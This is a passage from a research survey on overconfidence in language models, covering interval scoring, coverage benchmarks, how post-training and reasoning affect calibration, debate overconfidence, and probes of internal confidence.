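About 90% of a model's 90% ranges should contain the true value. This share is called coverage, and good coverage doesn't require any knowledge. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench* that a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth. A forecaster could even get exactly 90% coverage by giving infinite ranges for nine questions out of ten and an obviously wrong range for the tenth.

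The Winkler interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, prevents this by charging for width. For a range from L to U that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α,

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true value),

where the distance is zero if the true value lies inside. Lower is better. For a 90% range α is 0.1, so each unit of width costs 1 and each unit of distance outside the range costs 20.

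The factor 2/α makes this a proper scoring rule. Lowering the bottom of the range by one small unit adds one unit to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α units whenever the true value lies below the range. The expected increase and reduction are equal when the chance of the true value lying below the range is α/2. The same holds at the top, so a forecaster gets the best expected score for a 90% range by stating the 5th and 95th percentiles.

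The earlier sales example had a bell curve centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The table compares the correct 90% range with ranges that are half and twice as wide.

| Range | Width | Coverage | Expected Winkler score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 to 116 | 33 | 59% | 125 |
| 67 to 133 | 66 | 90% | 83 |
| 34 to 166 | 132 | 99.9% | 132 |

*FinBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial forecasts, has blunt names for the faults in the first and last rows: "recklessness" and "cowardice".

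When the quantities differ greatly in size, researchers usually take logarithms before scoring. Otherwise a small percentage error on a national budget would outweigh a large percentage error on the attendance at a football match.

Overprecision can be checked more directly when the true distribution is known. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) plans to ask people and models for whole distributions, and defines a stated distribution as overprecise if its average deviation is smaller than that of the true one. Most studies have to rely on coverage and the Winkler score because real questions have only one true value each.

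### How variance gets lost

In the coin-flip example, one hidden toss affected every coin in the series. Uncertainty that many events share in this way does not change the forecast for any one of them, but it can greatly affect their total.

Suppose a team plays 100 games and has a 60% chance of winning each. If that chance is known exactly and the games are independent, the number of wins has a variance of 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 and a standard deviation of 4.9. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, from about 50 to 70 wins.

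Now suppose that 60% is only the best estimate of the team's chance P, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The law of total variance splits the variance of the number of wins X into two parts:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | P)] + Var(E[X | P]).

The first part is the variance that would remain, on average, if P were known. The second is the variance in the expected number of wins because P itself is uncertain. (To derive the law, note that for a given P the average of X² is Var(X | P) + E[X | P]². Averaging this over P and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves the two parts.)

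For a given P, the variance is 100P(1 − P) and the expected number of wins is 100P. The average of P² is 0.6² + 0.08² = 0.3664, so the two parts are

- 100 × (0.6 − 0.3664) = 23.4
- 100² × 0.08² = 64.

The total variance is 87.4, which gives a standard deviation of 9.3 and a 95% range of about 18 wins on either side. The narrower range would contain the result only about 70% of the time.

The first part grows in proportion to the number of games, but the second grows with its square. The loss therefore gets worse as the total gets larger (these figures treat the distributions as bell curves):

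| Games | 95% range if the chance is exactly 60% | Correct 95% range | Coverage of the narrower range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | ±3.0 | ±3.4 | 92% |
| 100 | ±9.6 | ±18.3 | 70% |
| 1,000 | ±30 | ±160 | 29% |

For a single game, the two parts of the variance, 0.2336 and 0.0064, add up to 0.24, exactly the same as for a known 60% chance. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on single games and still give ranges for a season that are far too narrow. The missing variance is easy to overlook because the shared uncertainty gives any two games a correlation of only 0.027.

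Averaging repeated answers from a model can also produce intervals that are too narrow, if the errors are treated as independent. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to estimate how strongly various features predict an outcome such as a house price. The errors of separate answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, and the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. With a correlation of 0.95, averaging 20 answers reduces the standard deviation of the error by only about 2%. Treating the errors as independent would give a reduction of 78%, and the resulting 95% interval would contain the true value about 35% of the time.

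### Powers of ten

In *LLMs are Overconfident* (October 2025), Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues found that small commercial models failed to widen their ranges on a test called FermiEval. The test used 500 estimation questions from school science competitions, such as how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. Each answer is a power of ten, and the models gave ranges between two powers of ten at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%.

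The 99% ranges contained the listed answer only about 65% of the time, on average across GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model. (The paper's text names Grok-3-mini, but its results name Grok 4 Fast.) Three open models were overconfident too. Coverage also hardly rose with the level requested, as GPT-4o-mini's figures show:

| Level requested | Coverage of stated ranges | Coverage of ranges built from token probabilities |
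| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

For the last column, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini answer with a single whole number and recorded the probability of each candidate number. They then took the most probable numbers until their probabilities added up to the requested level. The better coverage suggests that the model's output layer holds uncertainty that its written ranges leave out, but at the 90% level these ranges had a worse Winkler score than the written ones (33 against 28). The paper describes the method both with and without a fitted temperature, and it is unclear which version produced these figures.

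A conformal correction, which widens ranges by an amount learned from questions with known answers, brought coverage close to the requested level. On average across the three models, it lowered the Winkler score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level.

Some of FermiEval's misses may come from errors in the answer key. One of the paper's four sample questions asks how many pennies would cover the state of Pennsylvania, and the key gives 10¹³. The state has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers about 2.85 square centimetres, so the right figure is about 4 × 10¹⁴. The test would therefore count a correct interval of "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" as a miss.

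The misses were also large. GPT-4o-mini's average Winkler score at the 99% level was 238, and each unit by which an answer falls outside the range adds 200. If those units are powers of ten, as the answers are, the 36% of ranges that missed were off by a factor of about a thousand on average. A few extreme misses could account for much of this, but errors that large look more like misunderstandings than slightly narrow ranges.

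### Quantities in the news

Newer and larger models do better on forecasts, though still not well enough. In April 2026, Qin and Andriushchenko published results for 11 models on 1,000 questions about quantities in news stories from September 2025 to January 2026. The models could search a fixed collection of older articles. Their 90% ranges had the following coverage:

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
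| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.5% |

Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. Coverage fell as the quantities grew. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10. For values above 100,000, most covered less than 65%, and several covered less than half.

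Coverage on real forecasts is probably lower than these figures. Two of the three sample questions in the paper are about facts that were public before September 2025: the annual climate finance that rich countries had promised to provide by 2035, and the death toll of the Air India crash in June 2025. A model with search could look up both.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranges were fairly wide but still missed the true value almost a third of the time. All the models tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the widths gave some indication of difficulty.

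More reasoning helped some models. The next table gives the coverage of 90% ranges when the prompt included background information but no search.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 improved by much. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on each figure is almost 3 points.

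When the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, coverage was 68% for GPT-5.4 and 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. Asking for 90% intervals raised coverage to only 75% and 74%. The models seem to have a default width that they adjust too little.

People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, possibly for a reason other than misjudging what they know. A blog post written with the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argues that people asked for a range are rewarded for informative answers, so they accept a higher risk of being wrong. "Between zero and a billion," for example, is safe but useless. A chatbot trained to be helpful might make the same trade, although Qin and Andriushchenko's results don't test this. Their study also didn't try a conformal correction.

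### Two meanings of "95% confidence interval"

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, April 2026) asked eleven models to estimate 400 population statistics, from personality traits by country to blood pressure and salaries. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Coverage was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The lowest coverage in this study was also the lowest in any of the studies discussed here, which may be partly due to an ambiguous prompt.

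One sample question asks for the percentage of people from Germany who are extremely high in conscientiousness, with "a 95% confidence interval". In survey statistics, that phrase normally refers to sampling error, how far the percentage among the people surveyed might be from the percentage in the whole population. Sampling error corresponds to the first part of the variance in the example of the 100 games. An interval that covers only sampling error leaves out the second part, the model's doubt about what the survey found.

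This reading alone could produce coverage about as low as Hobor and colleagues found. If a survey of 500 people gives a figure of 20%, the sampling error is about 3.5 points either way. Claude Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, or 4.6 points on a figure of 20%. A range of ±3.5 points around its guess would therefore miss more than half the time, even if the model's estimate of its own uncertainty were accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5's median error was around 90% of the true value, so the same range would nearly always miss.

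Ordinary overprecision would produce the same pattern, and the published results can't distinguish between the two explanations. A simple test would be to repeat the questions but ask for a range that the model is 95% sure contains the survey's figure.

The ambiguity might also explain why higher reasoning effort did not consistently improve coverage, even though the models gave wider ranges. A model that took the question to be about sampling error could use the extra effort to work out the survey's sample size and still not account for its own uncertainty about the true value.

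The conformal correction worked here too, bringing coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset. Hobor and colleagues conclude that the ranges needed to be 2 to 5 times as wide, but their formula places each end of the new range 2 to 5 original widths from the estimate, which makes the range 4 to 10 times as wide.

The prompts in the other studies are clearer. FermiEval's prompt refers to how much probability lies on a single power of ten, which can only mean the model's own distribution. Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a "prediction interval" for a future figure and told models to give wide ranges if they found no relevant articles. Sampling error can't explain the shortfalls in either study.

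*OPENESTIMATE*, by Renda, Ross and Andreas, offers the best comparison for Hobor and colleagues' result. It uses two of the same data sources, an American health survey and Glassdoor job listings, and adds a database of company finances. Its prompts told the models to express uncertainty about the population figure, not the variation between individuals. The models, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, gave a full distribution for each of 178 statistics.

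On the health and job data, more than 80% of the true values fell within two standard deviations of the best models' estimates, compared with the 95% expected for a bell curve. The models' distributions were somewhat too narrow for the health data and too wide for the job data. They were much too narrow for company finances, where covering 80% of the true values took about three standard deviations instead of the expected 1.3.

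These models were older than those in Hobor and colleagues' study but had much better coverage on the two shared sources, so at least part of the difference must come from the prompt, the format or the choice of statistics. Renda and colleagues also varied reasoning effort, temperature, the system prompt and how they asked for the distribution, and none of these changes had much effect. But all three ways of asking included the instruction about population uncertainty, so they couldn't measure that instruction's effect. They did not test a conformal correction.

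The best coverage came from a prompt that asked for ranges allowing for both parts of the variance, uncertainty about the true effect and sampling variability. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had six models read the plans of economics experiments and forecast the results. For five of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, 80% ranges contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. Only GPT-5.1, at 65.3%, was clearly below 80%. Wider ranges also tended to come with larger errors.

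Claude Opus 4.6 was tested in both this study and QuantSightBench. Its coverage was at most about 5 points below the target on the experiments but 16 points below it on the news questions, so newer models alone don't explain the better coverage. The prompt may have helped. The task may also be easier, since most effects in economics experiments are small and a range around zero will contain many of them. Vivalt's test also had results from only 21 to 36 papers per model, so it could miss a moderate shortfall.

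Another study from autumn 2026 found that a recent model still gave far too narrow ranges. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, had DeepSeek V4 Pro forecast how changes to machine-learning programs would affect their performance on 24 tasks. Its 80% ranges contained 51.4% of the results. When the prompt also included a written explanation of why the change should work, the ranges were 21% wider but contained 49.3% of the results. The model used a low effort setting, whereas Vivalt used the highest settings available.

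### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose a theory of why coverage in FermiEval stayed near 65% at every confidence level. They suppose that a model can infer a reasonable distribution for the answer but on each run uses only a slice of it, which they call a perception tunnel. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability and shifts at random from run to run, and the model treats it as the whole distribution.

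A 90% range then covers 90% of the slice, not 90% of the distribution. In general, if the underlying distribution is right,

coverage = β(1 − α).

With β = 0.65, coverage cannot exceed 65%, even when the model is asked for near-certainty. The next table compares this prediction with two simpler possibilities. In one, the model's distribution is a bell curve that is too narrow. In the other, the model gives the same range whatever confidence level the prompt requests.

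| Level requested | Tunnel with β = 0.65 | Narrow bell curve | Same range every time | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 33% | 29% | 62% | not tested |
| 90% | 59% | 63% | 62% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 84% | 62% | 64% |

The results rule out the narrow bell curve but fit the other two about equally well. Asking for 50% ranges would distinguish those two. QuantSightBench also provides evidence against the narrow bell curve, which would make the shortfall in coverage shrink as the confidence level rose. For three models tested at 80%, 90% and 95%, the shortfall grew. Those models widened their ranges somewhat at higher levels, so they weren't giving the same range every time.

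Simple errors could also explain the low coverage, and they would lower it by the same amount as the tunnel. Suppose that the ranges for a share 1 − β of the questions miss entirely, because the model misreads the units or the answer key is wrong, and that the ranges for the other questions are calibrated. Coverage is again β(1 − α). The penny question and the size of FermiEval's misses suggest that such errors account for some of the shortfall.

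The tunnel explanation makes a distinctive prediction about repeated runs. If the slice moves at random, the ranges should move with it, and pooling them should recover the full distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove that the correct lower end is the α/2 quantile of the lower ends from many runs. For example, with β = 0.65 and 90% ranges (α = 0.1), the lower ends would be spread evenly between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the full distribution. The point 5% of the way up that spread is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5, and the 5th percentile is the correct lower end for a 90% range. The same method works for the upper end, and it doesn't require knowing β.

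The paper reports no experiment with this remedy, and the theory doesn't seem to have been tested directly since. Zou and Liu's repeated answers provide an indirect test. If the full distribution is a bell curve and the model's estimate is the middle of its slice, a β of 0.65 implies a correlation of about 0.94 between the errors of two runs. That is within the range they measured, so it is consistent with the theory. But some of the uncertainty estimates in their study had a coverage of only 10%. A slice that narrow would make the estimates vary so much between runs that the correlation would be only about 0.6, and they found none below 0.92. In those cases the runs agreed on the same wrong answer, so pooling them would not have made the ranges wide enough.

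Vivalt's results are slightly more favourable to the theory. GPT-5.1, the one model whose ranges were clearly too narrow, also changed its forecasts most when given the same prompt again. Its average change was 0.040 standard deviations, compared with 0.011 to 0.019 for the others. A narrow tunnel would produce both the narrow ranges and the unstable forecasts, but so would a less reliable model. Collecting a few dozen ranges per question from GPT-5.1 and checking the coverage of the pooled range would test the theory more decisively.

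## Why models overstate their confidence

Researchers have attributed overconfidence to how companies train models, to the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and to a failure to report uncertainty that is present in the network's internal activity. If training is the cause, the same network should be better calibrated at an earlier stage of training. If reasoning is the cause, confidence should rise with the length of the reasoning. If reporting is the cause, researchers should be able to get a better probability from the network's internal activity than from its written answer.

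### What next-word prediction rewards

A language model begins as a base model, which learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Each prediction is penalized by the log score, and the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If passages of a certain kind continue with "yes" 70% of the time, the best probability for "yes" is 0.7.

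Training should also remove any general tendency towards extreme probabilities. If multiplying all the raw scores by some constant below 1 would lower the average penalty, training can make that change by shrinking the weights of the last layer. Once no constant helps, the derivative of the average penalty with respect to the constant is zero, which gives

average of x_y = average of Σ q_k x_k,

where x_k is the raw score of token k, q_k is its probability and y is the token that came next. The left side is the average score of the tokens that occurred, and the right side is the average score that the model's own probabilities predict. In an overconfident model the right side would be larger.

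This result holds only on average over all the training text, so a base model could still be overconfident about chemistry and underconfident about history. It also applies only to predicting what people write, which may be false. If one text in five names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model predicts the text best by giving "Sydney" a probability of 20%.

The argument doesn't cover stated probabilities. When a base model writes "I'm 90% sure", it is continuing a text plausibly. The training penalty depends on whether the original writer put "90" there, and that writer may have been overconfident.

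### What post-training changes

Researchers noticed early on that post-training, which turns a base model into a chatbot, harms calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attribute this finding to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), Tian and colleagues (2023) and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. Tian and colleagues also found that a chatbot's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities, which encouraged later researchers to ask models to state their confidence as a number.

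Those early studies tested chatbots only in the chat format, so the format itself could have caused the overconfidence. To separate the effect of the format from that of post-training, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models on MMLU in three ways: the base model with a plain prompt, the post-trained model with the same prompt, and the post-trained model with the chat format. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities.

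| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training accounts for most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format adds a little. All six models became more accurate after post-training but worse calibrated. Gemma 3 4B's expected calibration error of 0.421 almost equals its error rate of 0.419, which is what happens when a model gives nearly 100% probability to every answer it picks.

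The percentages that models stated were poorly calibrated even before post-training. When asked for a percentage for each of four options in turn, base models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.39. Only one option in four is right, so answering 25% every time would have given an ECE near zero, and always answering 0% would have given 0.25. An ECE above 0.25 is possible only if a model overstates some of its probabilities. Post-training and the chat format raised the average to 0.61.

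### Training on human preferences

One part of post-training uses people's preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the chatbot towards replies with a high reward. A penalty usually keeps it from straying too far from where it started. The best solution to that trade-off gives each reply y the probability

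π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the probability before this training, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The odds of answer A against answer B are therefore multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose a model starts with 70% on A and 30% on B, and that these are calibrated. If A's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and A's probability becomes 95%. Nothing in the formula depends on how often A is right.

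Preference training can raise stated confidence more directly. Leng and colleagues (2025), cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give confident replies higher scores, whether or not the replies are correct. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would learn to write "95%" where a base model might have written "70%".

If this were the whole explanation, post-training should push every model family in the same direction. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, compared eleven base models with their chat versions and found that it doesn't. They wrote 60 scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked for the probability of success and the probability of failure in separate prompts. Their measure is

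skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)),

in percentage points, averaged over the scenarios.

All five Qwen pairs moved down after post-training, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, while all four Llama pairs moved up, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The one Gemma pair rose by 53.5 points and the one Mistral pair fell by 2.8. (The Mistral result means little, because only 11% of the base model's replies were usable. For two of the Llama base models the figure was about 60%.)

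Cho and Koshiyama calculate skew by adding the probabilities a model gives to success and failure, then subtracting 100. Swapping success and failure does not change the result, so a positive skew means that the model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the prompt names, though Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave success about 57% and failure about 56% on average. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same fault in a stronger form, with probabilities for four mutually exclusive options adding up to far more than 100%.

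The shifts were not always harmful. Qwen3-14B became almost perfectly consistent, going from +16.1 to −0.1, while Qwen3-4B became less consistent, going from +0.4 to −15.5. The scenarios are invented and have no real outcomes, so the test can't measure whether either model became more overconfident about real events.

Even so, the results are evidence against a single cause. Post-training lowered the combined probability that Qwen3-4B gave to success and failure, but in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test it raised the same model's ECE for stated percentages from 0.45 to 0.65. A general increase in confidence would have raised both. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the model families differ because Qwen's training put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this hypothesis.

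### Rewards for right answers

Another kind of post-training uses problems with answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Unlike the log score, this reward favours certainty. Suppose that, on questions a model can't tell apart, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives A with probability q, its expected reward is

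0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

The average reward is highest when the model always answers A (q = 1), which would earn it 0.70. A model that kept its token probability for A calibrated at 0.7 would earn 0.58.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can maximise the reward by putting all its probability on one correct line of reasoning. They also claim that this is the only way to maximise it, but a model that spreads its probability over several correct lines of reasoning earns the same reward. So on questions the model can reliably answer, it can earn the maximum reward without being certain about the wording of its solution.

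They also trained Qwen3-8B in this way and tested it on 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. The part of the ECE from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was present before this training.

A reward that depends only on the answer is the same whether the model states a probability of 60% or 99%. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration doesn't emerge from a correctness reward and has to be trained for. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one reward that trains calibration, z − (c − z)², where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is a Brier penalty, so for any given answer, the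 model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that the answer is right.

### Reasoning that considers alternatives

Training with right/wrong rewards is a standard way to produce reasoning models, so they might be expected to be especially overconfident. Yet they were the better-calibrated group in LifeEval, and Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found the same on other tests. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary versions built on the same base models, using six sets of questions. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. (The published results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, are identical to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error.)

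On a trivia test, one reasoning model was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart, with an expected calibration error of 0.042 compared with 0.129. Better knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because the reasoning model got 72.7% of the questions right and the ordinary model 71.8%. The ordinary model chose one of the top two confidence bands for more than 80% of its answers.

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit one model's reasoning, removing the hedging words in one version and the alternatives and changes of course in another. They then gave each version back to the original model and asked again for its answer and confidence. The table shows the resulting ECE on two sets of factual questions.

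| Reasoning given to the model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without words such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and changes of course | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Reasoning that only supported the final answer was about as bad for calibration as no reasoning. Accuracy changed much less, staying between 70% and 73% on TriviaQA. When hedging words such as "maybe" were removed, the stated confidence rose, although the question and the evidence were the same. This suggests that the stated number partly follows the tone of the text before it.

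Ordinary chat models improved too when the prompt included three examples of this exploratory reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. So the benefit seems to come from the written reasoning itself and doesn't require a model trained to reason.

### When longer reasoning makes things worse

Reasoning can also entrench a mistake. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, describe a mechanism they call hypothesis lock-in:

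1. The first few tokens of the reasoning commit the model to a tentative answer.
2. Every later token depends on those tokens, so the text is more likely to support the tentative answer than to contradict it.
3. The model's confidence depends on how well the whole text hangs together, so it rises as supporting text accumulates.

If the model never abandons its first answer, more reasoning raises its confidence but leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the theory predicts a growing gap between the two. The paper's experiment, on 47 trick questions, is too small to test this properly.

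Token probabilities behave this way in other studies. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had models that process both images and text answer a question, reason further and answer again, with their earlier answers still in the context. After one round of further reasoning, the probability of the repeated answer was close to 100%, but the models were no more accurate.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compared a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model's immediate answers with its answers after reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points, but it raised the token probability of the leading answer on about two thirds of the 302 questions. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. This lock-in affected the model's token probabilities but not the confidence it stated to users, which was nearly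 the same with and without reasoning.

The best-known evidence that longer reasoning raises stated confidence is weaker than it looks. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from United Nations climate reports and asked it to guess the confidence label scientists had given each one, from "low confidence" to "very high confidence". As they raised the limit on reasoning from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's average label rose from 6% to 21.3% above the scientists' average. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum.

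These results show that the model overstated how sure climate scientists were, but they don't show how sure the model was of its own guesses. It could have chosen "high confidence" as the most likely label while giving that label only a 40% chance of being right. The test has no outcomes that could settle this question.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that when gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer about factual questions, it attempted more of them and gave more false answers. In one example, the model began with doubts, then invented details that seemed to confirm a wrong answer. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), by contrast, found that longer reasoning was associated with lower and better-calibrated confidence on tasks with several correct solutions. Models that reasoned briefly on these tasks stayed confident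 even when they missed many of the solutions.

The content of the reasoning probably matters more than its length. A model that searches for further solutions keeps finding reasons for doubt, whereas a model that lacks a fact can only elaborate on a guess. Yoon and colleagues also forced reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" at the end of their reasoning, but this did not reliably improve calibration. Hobor and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from extra reasoning for range estimates.

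### Debates that both sides expect to win

Researchers can detect overconfidence in a debate without knowing who won, because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions in three rounds. Each model privately stated its chance of winning after each of its speeches.

| Debate | After the first speech | After the last speech |
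| --- | --- | --- |
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' stated chances of winning should average 50%. In 61.7% of the 60 debates between different models, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance. Across all 240 debates in the study, including some between copies of the same model, the figure was 32.5%. A panel of AI judges picked the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, so a model could have had good reason to put its chances above 50% when opposing the motion, but it should then have put them below 50% when supporting it.

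The rise from 50.0% to 57.1% is the most striking result, since the prompt had already given the right answer. A small part of the rise may be a correction, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Max began at 36% and 43%. Moving both up to 50% would have raised the average over the ten models by 2 points, which leaves 5 points to explain some other way.

Lock-in is a plausible explanation for the rise in confidence during the debate. By the last round, a model's context contained three speeches in its own favour, which it would overweight if it relied more on its own text than on text from others. After each speech, a model had seen one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's, but this was equally true in the first round, so it can't explain the rise. Lock-in also fits the finding that confidence rose by only 3 points when the researchers told models to consider why the opponent might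 win as well as why they might.

Reasoning models were no less overconfident than chat models in these debates, in contrast to Yoon and colleagues' results. This may be because a debater is assigned one side and has to argue for it, which produces the kind of one-sided text that was worst for calibration in their editing experiment.

### Does the network hold a better estimate than it states?

If overconfidence arises only when a language model puts its uncertainty into words, its internal activity should contain a better estimate. Researchers look for one with a probe, a small model that takes that activity as input. They train the probe on many answers whose correctness they know, without changing the language model, and then test the probe on new questions.

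*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* did this for several models. The table compares probes with stated confidence for the forecasts, and with the best alternative the researchers tried for the mathematics problems. Those alternatives included recalibrated confidence numbers.

| Model and task | AUROC of probe | AUROC of alternative | ECE of probe | ECE of alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
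| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B after calibration training, mathematics | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

The first row is weak evidence of a hidden estimate because the probe halved the calibration error but ranked the forecasts no better than the model's stated probabilities did. A conversion table that replaced each stated probability with the frequency observed for it (for example, 93% with 70%) would do the same without access to the network's internals. The probe may have learned only this kind of conversion, since its training data included how often the model was right.

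Ranking ability is better evidence, because stretching or shrinking the numbers can't improve it. By this test, the internal activity of the GLM models and Qwen3-8B contained information missing from their stated confidence or token probabilities. The advantage of using internal activity is uncertain for GLM-4.7-Flash, because it shrank to 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111) after the researchers removed cases in which the written reasoning had already revealed the answer. For GLM-4.5-Air, it stayed clearly positive at 0.110.

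A probe can detect information that predicts whether an answer is correct even if the network never uses that information to evaluate its own answer. The forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the news articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and only 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't. A probe that detected only whether the articles mentioned the correct answer would have an AUROC of roughly 0.6. The probes for this model also worked about as well at the end of the prompt as after the reasoning, so they may be detecting how hard the question is.

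A probe that detects a general sense of confidence should also work on unfamiliar material. The forecasting probe still beat stated confidence on questions from two other news sources, but on one of them its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.140, three times its ECE on the original questions.

Other results do connect the internal signal to the model's forecasts. When the researchers removed real articles from the prompt or added misleading ones, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of 1,792 cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the forecast by more than 5 points but left the written reasoning unchanged, and the probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79% of them. This suggests that the probe and the stated probability draw on some of the same information, though a correlation can't establish that one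 produces the other.

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 3 27B, copying an internal signal from one question to another changed the confidence that the model stated. To count as something like a belief, such a signal should also affect what the model does, such as whether it answers or passes when a wrong answer loses points, and it should keep the same meaning across topics and ways of asking. A probe's high AUROC or low ECE doesn't establish either property.

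Probes can also estimate the spread of a numerical forecast. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and sampled 100 predictions for each. Their probes could recover the median and interquartile range of those predictions from the model's internal activity before it had written any digits.

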